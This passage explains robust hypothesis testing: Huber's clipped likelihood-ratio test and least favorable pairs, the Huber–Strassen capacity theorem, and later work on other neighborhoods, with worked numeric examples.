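Clipping is a natural idea, and many pairs of limits would prevent disasters. Huber derived the limits from the neighborhoods. Let the true distribution lie in the ε-contamination neighborhood of P₀ under one hypothesis and in that of P₁ under the other. Write r(x) for p₁(x)/p₀(x). His least favorable pair, Q₀ from the neighborhood of P₀ and Q₁ from the neighborhood of P₁, has the densities

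- q₀(x) = (1 − ε)p₀(x) where r(x) < c″, and (1 − ε)p₁(x)/c″ where r(x) ≥ c″
- q₁(x) = (1 − ε)p₁(x) where r(x) > c′, and c′(1 − ε)p₀(x) where r(x) ≤ c′.

To make P₀ look like P₁, nature puts its contaminant on the observations that favor P₁ most strongly, spreading it so that q₁/q₀ has the constant value c″ there. Under P₁ it does the reverse. Between the limits neither contaminant is present and the factor 1 − ε cancels, so q₁/q₀ equals r. The ratio of the least favorable densities is therefore the clipped ratio π everywhere.

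Both densities must have total probability 1, and this fixes the limits:

P₁(r ≥ c″)/c″ − P₀(r ≥ c″) = ε/(1 − ε)

c′P₀(r ≤ c′) − P₁(r ≤ c′) = ε/(1 − ε).

At c″ = 1 the left-hand side of the upper equation is the total variation distance d between P₀ and P₁, the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The left-hand side falls toward zero as c″ grows, so the equation has a solution above 1 exactly when d > ε/(1 − ε). The other equation has a solution below 1 under the same condition.

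This is also the condition for the two neighborhoods not to overlap. A distribution in both must have a density of at least (1 − ε) max(p₀, p₁) everywhere. Since max(p₀, p₁) integrates to 1 + d, such a distribution exists only if (1 − ε)(1 + d) ≤ 1, that is, d ≤ ε/(1 − ε). If the neighborhoods overlap, some distribution is compatible with both hypotheses, and no amount of data can separate the hypotheses.

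In the example, d = 0.5, so ε must be below 1/3. At 1/3 both neighborhoods contain (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). For ε = 0.1, the equation for the upper limit is 0.6/c″ − 0.1 = 1/9, which gives c″ = 2.84, and by symmetry c′ = 0.35. The pair and its ratios are:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| P₁ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| p₁/p₀ | 0.17 | 1 | 6 |
| Q₀ | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
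| Q₁ | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| q₁/q₀ | 0.35 | 1 | 2.84 |

Nature has multiplied every probability in P₀ by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on outcome 3.

Replacing one observation of outcome 1 with outcome 3 multiplies the unclipped product by 36 and the clipped one by 8.1. Clipping therefore changes the measured strength of the evidence, but it may not change the decision. With a threshold of 1, both products favor P₁ when outcome 3 is more frequent than outcome 1 and P₀ when it is less frequent, so the two tests always agree in this symmetric example. A test that rejects P₀ when outcome 3 occurs at least two more times than outcome 1 in three observations has a level of 1.0% and a power of 54% if the models are exact. With 10% contamination, its level may be as high as 3.6% and its power as low as 39%.

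Clipping can also reverse a decision when an outcome is impossible, or nearly so, under one of the models. With P₀ = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the same P₁ and ε, the limits are 0.35 and 5.4. The mistaken outcome 3 now multiplies the product by 5.4 instead of making it infinite. Two observations of outcome 1 outweigh it, since 0.35 × 0.35 × 5.4 is about 0.67, and 99 of them make the case for P₀ overwhelming.

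Huber solved the problem for total variation neighborhoods too, and again the optimal test clips the ratio. The neighborhoods there are larger, and ε has to be below d/2, a condition that Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, state explicitly. A third kind of contamination had to wait much longer. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found the least favorable pair for subtractive contamination, in which nature can't add observations but can selectively suppress them, so that no outcome's probability rises by more than a factor of 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, the example comes out as follows:

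| Neighborhood | Q₀ | Ratio for outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 6 |
| Subtractive | (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) | 5.09 |
| Contamination | (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) | 2.84 |
| Total variation | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 2.5 |

Suppression does little harm here, because outcome 3 is rare under P₀ and remains rare when some of the other outcomes are hidden. Planting false observations does much more harm.

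### Why the clipped test is minimax for every sample size

The proof starts with a single observation. Huber had to show that, of all distributions in the neighborhood of P₀, Q₀ makes large values of π most probable. Take any t with c′ ≤ t < c″. For a member Q of the neighborhood with contaminant H,

Q(π > t) = (1 − ε)P₀(π > t) + εH(π > t) ≤ (1 − ε)P₀(π > t) + ε.

The right-hand side is the upper probability of the event π > t. Q₀ attains it, because its contaminant lies entirely where π = c″. If t is below c′, the probability is 1 for every member, and if t is c″ or more, it is 0. So Q₀(π > t) is at least as large as Q(π > t) for every member Q and every t, a relation called stochastic dominance. By the same argument, Q₁ gives small values of π the highest probability of any member of its neighborhood.

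To extend the argument to n observations, we generate the clipped ratios under Q and Q₀ from the same random numbers. For each observation, we draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the u-quantile of π under each distribution. By stochastic dominance, the value under Q₀ is never smaller than the value under Q. Since all the values are positive, the product of n of them is also never smaller under Q₀. The clipped test therefore wrongly rejects P₀ most often under Q₀, whatever its threshold. Likewise, it wrongly keeps P₀ most often under Q₁.

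The clipped test with level α is the ordinary likelihood ratio test for Q₀ against Q₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with level at most α under Q₀ has more power under Q₁. This includes every test whose level is at most α over the whole neighborhood of P₀, since Q₀ is in that neighborhood. The clipped test's power under Q₁ is its lowest power over the whole neighborhood of P₁, so no test that keeps the worst-case level at α can guarantee more power. This is why the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robust inference* describes Huber's result as an extension of the lemma.

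This argument does not require n to be large or the contaminant to be symmetric, and the contaminant may change from one observation to the next. Fauß and colleagues point out that the observations may also depend on one another, as long as the distribution of each one, given those before it, stays within the neighborhood. This extra freedom does not make the worst case any worse, because independent draws from Q₀ or Q₁ already attain it.

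The same pair is least favorable for every threshold, every sample size and every weighting of the two errors. With an ordinary saddle point, the least favorable pair could change with the threshold or the sample size. Fauß and colleagues stress that this property is strong and that many sets of distributions lack it. Huber and Volker Strassen determined in 1973 which sets have it. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, showed that whenever a minimax test for finite samples exists, it coincides with the solution of the corresponding large-sample problem, which is often easier to solve. He used this result to derive the test for total variation neighborhoods with a different radius around each hypothesis.

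Once the pair is known, it also shows what the protection costs. Vallinayagam and colleagues use a standard result by which the number of observations needed to make both errors small is proportional, up to a constant factor, to 1/h², where

h² = Σ(√q₀(x) − √q₁(x))²

is the squared Hellinger distance. In the three-outcome example, contamination of 10% lowers it from 0.42 to 0.18, so the statistician needs roughly 2.4 times as many observations. For some pairs of distributions, the required number can jump after a tiny change in ε.

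Setting the threshold takes some computation, because the level depends on the distribution of the product under Q₀. Huber also proposed a version that stops early once the product is large or small enough, but Saha and Ramdas note that he did not explain how to calculate its thresholds for a given level. The 1965 paper stood alone in the robustness literature for several years. According to Fauß and colleagues, engineers took it up in the early 1970s because they had to detect signals in radio noise with occasional strong bursts.

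### From the test to an estimate (1968)

Huber had assumed symmetry in 1964 to avoid the bias that dominates in very large samples. In a survey printed in *Selected Statistical Papers 2* (1973), by Huber, Runnenburg and colleagues, he argued that a practicing statistician would consider a sample of that size unreasonably large, and concluded that only a theory for finite samples could settle the matter. He also wanted such a theory because a student of his had simulated samples of five observations from mixtures like Tukey's, and the mean, the trimmed mean and a version of Huber's estimator had almost the same variance. Huber wondered whether the estimators that are optimal in large samples had anything to do with the best ones in small samples.

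In "Robust confidence limits" (1968), Huber answered the question by turning the test into an estimator. Suppose that a fraction ε of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution H, that the rest are normal with unknown center θ and standard deviation 1, and that an error of more than *a* is unacceptable. An estimator T can then fail in two ways, with T > θ + *a* or T < θ − *a*. Huber looked for the estimator that minimizes the larger of these two error probabilities in the worst case over the neighborhood.

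He began with the test between two normal distributions with centers −a and a. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio is 2ax, so clipping the ratio amounts to clipping x at some −k and k, which gives the function ψ₀ from the 1964 paper. The test selects the center a if Σψ₀(xᵢ) is positive and −a if it is negative.

If the two centers shift together, the test compares t − a with t + a. As t increases, the sum Σψ₀(xᵢ − t) changes sign at a value T, which is Huber's M-estimator. If T overshoots the true center θ by more than a, the sum is still nonnegative at t = θ + a. There the test compares θ with θ + 2a, and it either chooses θ + 2a or ties. The estimator's overshoot probability is therefore the test's error probability, which the 1965 theorem bounds for every contaminant. The same holds for undershooting.

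No other translation-invariant estimator can have a smaller worst-case error, because checking whether that estimator is positive would give a test between −a and a that beats the minimax test. The estimator that Huber had justified for large samples and symmetric contaminants is therefore also optimal for every sample size and every contaminant, with a suitable choice of k.

The equation for the upper clipping limit becomes an equation for k:

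e^(−2ak)Φ(a − k) − Φ(−a − k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The sample size n does not appear in it. For a given *a* and ε, more data reduce the probability of an unacceptable error but leave the best k unchanged. For ε = 0.05 the solutions are:

| Acceptable error a | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best k | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

These are all well below 1.40, the value Huber's 1964 formula gives for the same ε. Stronger clipping is worthwhile if the contaminant can lie on one side.

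The neighborhoods must not overlap, which limits the accuracy one can demand. The total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 2Φ(a) − 1, so their neighborhoods are disjoint only if *a* is greater than Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))). This bound is the maximum bias of the median, 0.066 for ε = 0.05. As *a* falls toward it, k falls to 0 and the estimator becomes the median. A statistician who uses more data to demand a smaller error should therefore clip harder. Fraiman and colleagues used large-sample approximations to calculate intervals with half-lengths of 0.265 for 100 observations and 0.157 for 500. For these values of *a*, Huber's exact equation gives k = 0.78 and k = 0.55, close to their 0.84 and 0.55.

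Huber worked out a case with only two observations, a = 1 and ε = 0.043, for which k = 1. Ruckdeschel and Kohl recomputed it in *Computation of Finite Sample Risks of M-Estimators on Neighborhoods* and confirmed his worst-case error probability of 0.140 on each side. The mean of the two observations does only slightly worse. It overshoots with probability 0.079 if the data are clean, and up to 0.156 if contamination can send an observation arbitrarily far to the right. The gap widens quickly with more observations. With ten, the mean's worst-case error probability is 0.36, because at least one observation is more likely to be contaminated, while that of Huber's estimator is below 0.03.

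If the only two observations are −3 and 5, their clipped deviations from T cancel for every T between −2 and 4. Huber's minimax rule picks one of the two ends of this range at random, with equal probability. Ruckdeschel and Kohl point out that the midpoint, which would seem more sensible, isn't minimax. Such ties have positive probability for every even n, but this probability falls exponentially, so the random choice soon stops mattering in practice.

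The construction requires the likelihood ratio to increase with x, as it does for normal distributions and any other with a concave log-density. For the Cauchy distribution, the ratio rises and then falls back toward 1. The clipped test is still minimax, but shifting it no longer gives a sum that changes sign only once, so the step from test to estimator fails. Ruckdeschel and Kohl regard exact worst-case results for finite samples as exceptional, and say that robust statistics must usually rely on large-sample approximations or simulation.

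## Huber and Strassen's theorem on capacities (1973)

Huber's 1965 proof depends on a special property of contamination neighborhoods. Once the clipped likelihood ratio π is fixed, a single member Q₀ of the neighborhood maximizes the probability that π > t for every t. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, asked which other credal sets contain such a member. Their answer is an inequality that the set's upper probability must satisfy.

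Huber and Strassen had each already reached part of the theorem. According to Augustin (1999), *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, Strassen proved a version for finite sample spaces in 1964 and noticed a year later that a weaker condition was enough. Huber had meanwhile more or less guessed the least favorable pair for contamination and then shown that the guess was right.

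### Capacities and two-alternation

A capacity v assigns a number to every event. It gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never decreases when the event grows. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive. Gustave Choquet introduced such functions in the 1950s for problems in potential theory. A capacity is two-alternating if

v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal. The inequality means that adding some outcomes to a large event raises v by no more than adding the same outcomes to a smaller event inside it. The matching lower probability, 1 − v(Aᶜ), satisfies the reverse inequality and is called two-monotone, so the two names refer to the same condition on a credal set.

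The upper probability of a contamination neighborhood is v(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty A, and v(∅) = 0. It is two-alternating, meaning that v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. If A and B overlap, ε appears twice on each side, and the two sides are equal because P is additive. They are also equal if A or B is empty. If A and B are nonempty and disjoint, the inequality is strict, because v(A∩B) = 0 and ε appears once on the left but twice on the right. It appears twice on the right because v(A) is computed with all the contamination in A, and v(B) with all of it in B.

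Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, gives an argument that covers many neighborhoods at once. Suppose that v(A) = f(P(A)) for nonempty A, where f is concave, continuous and equal to 1 at 1. P(A) and P(B) lie between P(A∩B) and P(A∪B), and the two pairs have the same sum. Since f is concave, f(P(A)) + f(P(B)) is at least f(P(A∩B)) + f(P(A∪B)), which makes v two-alternating. Total variation neighborhoods are also two-alternating, since for them f(x) = min(x + ε, 1).

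Not every reasonable credal set has the property. Suppose we toss two coins and know that each is fair, but know nothing about how the tosses depend on each other. We number the outcomes 1 for heads-heads, 2 for heads-tails, 3 for tails-heads and 4 for tails-tails. The coins might always agree, which gives the distribution (½, 0, 0, ½), or always disagree, which gives (0, ½, ½, 0). The credal set consists of all mixtures of these two distributions.

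Let A = {1, 2} be the event that the first coin lands heads and B = {1, 3} the event that the second does. Both have probability ½ under every member. The event of at least one head, A ∪ B = {1, 2, 3}, has upper probability 1, because the coins may always disagree. The event of two heads, A ∩ B = {1}, has upper probability ½, because they may always agree. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore 1½, and the right-hand side is 1.

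Different members of the credal set attain the two upper probabilities on the left. A member that makes two heads as likely as possible makes at least one head as unlikely as possible. Two-alternation rules out this conflict. Under Choquet's conditions, one member of the credal set attains the upper probability of every event in a chain, where each event is contained in the next. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) rely on the same fact in their work on conditional probability. The events π > t form such a chain.

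### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the null hypothesis consists of all distributions whose probabilities never exceed a two-alternating capacity v₀, and that the alternative is the corresponding set for v₁. The theorem also assumes some continuity conditions, which hold automatically when there are finitely many outcomes. Then there are a member Q₀ of the null hypothesis and a member Q₁ of the alternative, with likelihood ratio π, such that for every t ≥ 0

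Q₀(π > t) = v₀(π > t) and Q₁(π ≤ t) = v₁(π ≤ t).

At every threshold, Q₀ gives the largest probability of a false rejection in its set, and Q₁ gives the largest probability of a miss in its set. The Neyman–Pearson test between Q₀ and Q₁ is therefore minimax for the two sets. Augustin compares the pair to the hardliners of two parties, since anyone who convinces the hardliners has convinced all the members.

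If the two sets overlap, any common member can serve as both Q₀ and Q₁, so the theorem still holds but is useless. Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, shows that two such sets are disjoint exactly when some event's upper probability under the null hypothesis is smaller than its lower probability under the alternative. In the three-outcome example, with P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and ε = 0.1, outcome 3 is such an event, because its probability is at most 0.19 in the neighborhood of P₀ and at least 0.54 in the neighborhood of P₁.

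The proof starts from rejection regions and only later arrives at distributions. For each weight t, choose the region A that minimizes

t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ).

This is the worst-case error of a test that rejects on A, if a false rejection counts t times as much as a miss. As t grows, the best region should shrink. For an arbitrary credal set, it may instead take in new outcomes. Two-alternation lets one choose the regions so that this never happens.

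To see why, take two weights s < t with best regions A and B respectively. Applying the inequality to v₀ and to v₁, and using v₀(A∩B) ≤ v₀(B) for the remaining weight t − s, we get

[s·v₀(A∪B) + v₁((A∪B)ᶜ)] + [t·v₀(A∩B) + v₁((A∩B)ᶜ)]
≤ [s·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ)] + [t·v₀(B) + v₁(Bᶜ)].

The brackets on the right are the smallest possible values for the weights s and t, so neither bracket on the left can be smaller than its counterpart. Each must therefore equal its counterpart. So A∪B is a best region for s, and A∩B, which lies inside it, is a best region for t. In this way one can replace all the best regions with a nested family that shrinks as t grows.

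A nested family of regions defines a function π on the outcomes, where π(x) is the value of t at which x drops out of the region. If v₀ and v₁ are ordinary probabilities, the best region for t consists of the outcomes with p₁/p₀ > t, and π is the usual likelihood ratio. For capacities, π takes the place of a likelihood ratio, and we can define it before choosing a distribution from either set.

In the three-outcome example the calculation takes a few lines. The upper probabilities near P₀ are 0.19 for {3} and 0.46 for {2, 3}, and near P₁ they are 0.19 for {1} and 0.46 for {1, 2}. The best regions are:

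| Weight t | Best rejection region | Worst-case weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | all outcomes | t |
| 0.35 to 1 | {2, 3} | 0.46t + 0.19 |
| 1 to 2.84 | {3} | 0.19t + 0.46 |
| Above 2.84 | none | 1 |

Outcome 3 drops out last, when 0.19t + 0.46 reaches 1, at t = 0.54/0.19, or about 2.84. The values of π for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.35, 1 and 2.84. These are Huber's clipped ratios from 1965, obtained here without an explicit clipping step.

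We still need to find Q₀ and Q₁. For Q₀, we add the outcomes one at a time, starting with the largest π, and give each outcome the amount by which it raises v₀. Outcome 3 raises v₀ from 0 to 0.19, outcome 2 raises it to 0.46 and outcome 1 raises it to 1, so Q₀ = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19). By construction, Q₀ attains the upper probability of every region in the chain. If we build any other event B in the same order, each outcome joins a subset of the event it joined in the full chain, so by two-alternation it raises v₀ by at least as much. Adding up the increases gives Q₀(B) ≤ v₀(B), so Q₀ belongs to the credal set.

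Building Q₁ from v₁ in the opposite order gives (0.19, 0.27, 0.54). At the weight t at which an outcome x drops out, the regions with and without x are equally good, so t times the increase in v₀ due to x equals the increase in v₁. Hence tq₀(x) = q₁(x), and π is the likelihood ratio of the pair. If several outcomes drop out together, the equation fixes only their total probabilities, and dividing those totals so that the ratio is the same for each outcome requires a further argument.

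### One pair for every level and sample size

The pair does not depend on t, so the statistician can choose the significance level after finding the pair. She can also choose the sample size afterwards, because Huber's 1965 argument for n observations used only the dominance property for one observation, which the theorem guarantees. Gül states that a pair with this property for one observation has it for every finite sample size and, conversely, that a pair that works for all finite samples must have the property for one observation.

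Huber and Strassen also characterized the pair without mentioning tests. As Fauß and Zoubir (2015), in *Old Bands, New Tracks*, present the result, a pair is least favorable if it minimizes

∫ Ψ(p₀/(p₀ + p₁)) d(P₀ + P₁)

over the two sets for every convex function Ψ with a continuous second derivative. Each Ψ gives a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. In general, the closest pair by one measure is not the closest by another. For two-alternating capacities, one pair is closest by all of them. In the three-outcome example, contamination reduces the total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.35 and the relative entropy, another common measure, from 0.90 to 0.37. No other members of the two neighborhoods come closer by either measure.

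Huber similarly derived his 1964 estimator from the distribution with the least Fisher information about its center. In *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities*, Bednarski (1982) shows that Q₀, Q₁ is the least informative pair that the two sets allow, in the statistician Lucien Le Cam's sense. Roughly, if a decision depends on which of two distributions is true, observations from any other pair, one from each set, let someone decide at least as well as observations from this pair.

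Besides contamination and total variation, the theorem covers the band model, which Saleem Kassam proposed in 1981. In this model, the density must lie between given lower and upper curves. Fauß and Zoubir describe this as contamination with a limit on how much the contaminant can add at each point. They find the usual contamination model too optimistic in assuming that most of the data follow the nominal model exactly, and too pessimistic in allowing any kind of outlier. The upper probability of a band is the measure given by the lower curve plus a concave function of the area between the curves, so it is two-alternating by Buja's argument. Fauß and Zoubir still returned to the problem because Kassam's solution distinguished four cases and involved up to six constants, whereas their algorithm has to determine only two.

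The theorem guarantees that a least favorable pair exists but gives no formula for it, so the pair has to be found separately. Minimizing over all regions directly is easy with three outcomes, which have eight regions, but 30 outcomes have about a billion. Augustin's survey describes how Helmut Rieder, Bednarski, Ferdinand Österreicher and Robert Hafner derived formulas for particular neighborhoods. Augustin's algorithm for finite sample spaces uses linear programming and does not assume a particular type of neighborhood.

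### Normal distributions and the missing compactness

For infinite sample spaces, Huber and Strassen's definition of a capacity included a continuity condition. If closed sets F₁, F₂, … shrink to a set F, then v(F₁), v(F₂), … must fall to v(F). On the real line, contamination violates this condition. The half-lines [1, ∞), [2, ∞), … shrink to the empty set, for which v = 0, but each has upper probability greater than ε because the contaminant can lie arbitrarily far out. The theorem as printed in 1973 therefore did not apply to the contaminated normal distribution, the example from which robust statistics had started. Huber's direct proof of 1965 was unaffected.

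Rieder filled part of the gap in 1977 for neighborhoods that combine contamination with total variation. He first found the function π and then constructed the pair. Bednarski's 1981 paper covered upper probabilities of the form f(P(A)) with f concave. He replaced f near 0 with a straight line through the origin, which gives a smaller capacity that satisfies the continuity condition. He then showed that the same regions remain optimal, provided that P₀ and P₁ agree on which events have probability 0 and that f(x) reaches 1 at some x < 1. The second condition excludes pure contamination, where f(x) = (1 − ε)x + ε reaches 1 only at x = 1.

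Bednarski also found that π is usually a nondecreasing function of a truncated likelihood ratio, so Huber's clipping is common among these neighborhoods, not peculiar to contamination. One of Bednarski's examples is the set of distributions that give no event more than c times its nominal probability, with c > 1. He noted in 1981 that the optimal ratio for this set is clipped. With c = 1 + ε, the set is the subtractive contamination for which Vallinayagam and colleagues worked out the pair in 2026.

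Buja removed the extra conditions by changing the topology, the rule for which points count as close together. The continuity condition fails for contamination only when the sets shrink to the empty set. In a compact space, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, closed sets cannot do this unless one of them is already empty, so the condition holds. A theorem of Kuratowski lets one match the points of the real line with those of this interval so that events correspond to events. The matching does not preserve distances, but error probabilities do not depend on them. One can therefore apply the 1973 theorem on the interval and carry the resulting pair back to the line.

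Buja thought a proof without topology should be possible, since distances are irrelevant to the problem. A referee doubted it, pointing out that many facts about probabilities on infinite spaces need topological assumptions even though their statements do not mention topology. Buja left the question open.

### Relative entropy and Wasserstein neighborhoods

The theorem does not cover some popular neighborhoods. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, considers one of these, the set of all densities g whose relative entropy with respect to a nominal density f is below some limit. This relative entropy is the average of log(g/f) when g is true. Levy regards Huber's sets as suited to data with outliers, and the entropy sets as suited to models that come from physical theory with a few estimated parameters.

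For one observation and equally likely hypotheses, Levy finds a saddle point under some symmetry and monotonicity assumptions. The resulting test is nearly the opposite of Huber's. It changes extreme likelihood ratios only by a constant factor instead of clipping them, and it flattens ratios near 1 to exactly 1. Weakly informative observations therefore provide no evidence under the least favorable distributions, and the test decides partly at random when one occurs. Putting even a small fixed fraction of the probability where the nominal density is nearly zero makes the relative entropy very large, so these neighborhoods exclude the gross errors that made clipping necessary.

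The upper probability of a relative-entropy neighborhood is two-alternating, because the largest probability the neighborhood gives an event is a concave function of the event's nominal probability. But the theorem also requires the hypothesis to include every distribution below the capacity, and this neighborhood does not. With three outcomes, limits on the probabilities of events always cut out a polygon from the triangle of all distributions, whereas a relative-entropy neighborhood has a curved boundary. The theorem supplies a least favorable pair for the larger set defined by the same upper probabilities. Augustin points out that such a pair also solves the original problem if it lies in the original sets, though this is not guaranteed.

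Gül reports that relative-entropy neighborhoods have no least favorable pairs with the dominance property. A minimax test for one observation exists if the test may randomize its decisions, as Levy's does. This randomization does not carry over to a product of likelihood ratios, so one cannot build the test for many observations from the test for one.

His result that a pair for finite samples must also solve the large-sample problem gives a way to check a new type of neighborhood. The large-sample problem is to find the members that maximize the overlap ∫ g₁ᵘg₀¹⁻ᵘ, with the exponent u chosen to minimize this maximum. One can solve this problem first, often numerically, and then test the solution for dominance. If the solution is unique and fails the test, no pair for finite samples exists. The solution may still be useful because it remains optimal for the rate at which errors vanish in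 large samples.

Wasserstein neighborhoods are closer to current work in machine learning. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) considers a statistician who has only a small training sample from each of two unknown nominal distributions. Huber's neighborhoods are of little use here, because two samples of continuous measurements typically have no value in common. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 0 or infinite at every observed point and undefined everywhere else. Clipping this ratio gives a rule that separates the training samples but provides no basis for classifying new observations. A Wasserstein neighborhood can move probability from an observed point to nearby values, so it takes account of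 how close a new observation is to the old ones.

Xie and colleagues prove that one can find least favorable distributions for equally weighted errors by solving a finite convex optimization problem, and that these distributions can place all their probability on the observed points. The size of the problem depends on the number of training observations, not on the number of measurements in each. Other weights lead to similar problems, but the statistician has to solve a new one for each weight, whereas under Huber and Strassen's conditions a single solution would work for every weight.

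### What the necessity result requires

Huber and Strassen described their condition as "in a certain sense also necessary". For a finite sample space, the precise statement concerns a credal set M that contains every distribution compatible with its own upper probabilities. If every distribution Q outside M forms a least favorable pair with some member of M, then the upper probability of M must be two-alternating. Lembcke (1988), in *The Necessity of Strongly Subadditive Capacities for Neyman-Pearson Minimax Tests*, extended this to infinite spaces such as the real line, for sets that are compact in a suitable sense.

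The result requires a least favorable pair for every possible alternative, so a set that is not two-alternating may still have such a pair in the particular problem a statistician wants to solve. Augustin argues that statisticians overlooked this and took two-alternation to be a requirement for minimax testing in general, so research concentrated on sets with that property. In a longer version of his paper, *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs* (1999), he cites Huber, who had called two-alternation the crucial property for obtaining a neat theory.

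Augustin's main example uses normal observations with standard deviation 1, whose mean can be anywhere between −1 and 0 under the null hypothesis and between 1 and 2 under the alternative. Neither set of distributions has a two-alternating upper probability, but the distributions with means 0 and 1, the two closest means, form a least favorable pair for every level and sample size. This is because the likelihood ratio of any two of these normal distributions is monotone in the observation, so raising the mean makes rejection more likely, whatever the threshold.

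Augustin shows that when contamination is then added, it is enough, under mild conditions, to find the least favorable pair for the uncontaminated sets and surround each member with a neighborhood. With 5% contamination, the example reduces to Huber's test between normal distributions with means 0 and 1, which clips the logarithm of each likelihood ratio at −0.95 and 0.95. Augustin's result is useful in practice because scientists rarely have two fully specified distributions to compare.

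The two coins are an example with no least favorable pair. Suppose the alternative is the single distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), in which both coins favor heads. For every weight t on a false rejection between 0.6 and 1.4, rejecting when the first coin lands heads is a minimax test, and this event has probability ½ under every member of the null hypothesis. The least favorable member gives two heads the probability ½ − 0.2/t. For t = 0.8 this is ¼, which makes the coins independent. For t = 1.2 it is ⅓, so the coins agree two thirds of the time. The worst dependence therefore changes with t, and no member is least favorable for both weights.

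Augustin calls a pair locally least favorable if it works for one fixed significance level. Such pairs exist under much weaker conditions than two-alternation, and they still reduce the problem to an ordinary test between two distributions. But nobody has shown how to get the pair for n observations from the pair for one. For two-alternating sets, a statistician with 100 observations can solve the problem for one observation and multiply the likelihood ratios, whereas with locally least favorable pairs she may have to solve a problem about all 100 at once.

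Augustin also quotes a 1981 report by Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of credal sets. Walley saw no rationality argument for two-monotonicity "beyond its computational convenience". Wallner (2003), in *Bi-elastic Neighbourhood Models*, likewise suspects that nobody has a good philosophical reason for it, and constructs neighborhoods without it that are nearly as easy to handle. The coin example supports this view, because someone who knows that each coin is fair and knows nothing about their dependence has made no mistake, and it would be odd to ask her to enlarge her credal set merely to satisfy an inequality. Two-monotonicity is still very convenient, since with it she doesn't have to solve a new problem for every level and sample size.

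### Whether the pair can replace the credal set

Once the statistician has found Q₀ and Q₁, she can carry out the test without the two credal sets. She could not have started with Q₀ as her model and left out the sets, because Q₀ depends on the alternative as well as on the neighborhood of P₀. In the three-outcome example, if P₁ changes to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and ε stays at 0.1, outcome 2 becomes the strongest evidence against P₀, so the least favorable contamination moves there. The least favorable member near P₀ then changes from (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) to (0.54, 0.37, 0.09), although the statistician's uncertainty about P₀ has not changed.

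Suppose she ignores this and keeps the old Q₀ for the new problem. She considers rejecting P₀ if three observations in a row are outcome 2. Under the old Q₀ this has probability 0.27³, or 2.0%, so she believes her test has a level of 2%. The correct worst-case probability is 0.37³, or 5.1%. Her test is not robust at the level she states, because the old Q₀ was the worst case for a different problem.

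No single distribution would avoid the problem, because the upper probabilities of the three outcomes over the neighborhood of P₀ are 0.64, 0.37 and 0.19, which add up to 1.20, and no distribution can attain all of them. A statistician who knows which hypotheses she will test can compute the least favorable pair and then no longer needs the set, but she has to keep it if she does not yet know what she will be asked.

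## Rival methods, evidence from data and the choice of ε (1968 onward)

Huber's method requires the statistician to choose a neighborhood and its radius before looking for a procedure. Other approaches to bad data skip that step. In his doctoral thesis of the late 1960s, Frank Hampel asked how a given estimator responds to contamination. Many practitioners discard suspicious values before averaging, and others replace the normal distribution with a model that gives large errors a higher probability.

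### The influence function and the breakdown point

Let T(F) be the value to which an estimator converges when the observations come from F. Now let a small fraction ε of them take the single value x, and write δₓ for the distribution that puts all its probability there. Hampel's influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)]/ε as ε → 0.

A fraction ε of observations at x therefore shifts the estimate by about ε·IF(x). For normal data with standard deviation 1, the influence function of the mean is x, which is unbounded. For the median it is −1.25 to the left of the center and 1.25 to the right. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x)/E[ψ′], the pull of an observation at x converted into units of the estimate. The largest absolute value of the influence function is the gross-error sensitivity, γ.

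Hampel looked for the M-estimator with the smallest variance V for normal data among those with γ at most K. The notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* give a short solution. Scale ψ so that E[zψ(z)] = 1 for a standard normal z, which does not change the estimator. Then V is E[ψ²] and γ is the largest value of ψ. For any constant β,

E[(ψ − βz)²] = E[ψ²] − 2β + β²,

so the ψ with the smallest variance is also the one closest to the straight line βz. If ψ has to stay between −K and K, the closest choice is the line itself, cut off at those limits. One then picks β to satisfy the scaling condition. The result is Huber's clipped estimator, although Hampel's problem mentions no neighborhood.

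The notes also explain why the two problems have the same solutions. For a nondecreasing ψ, the worst variance over Huber's neighborhood is

V/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

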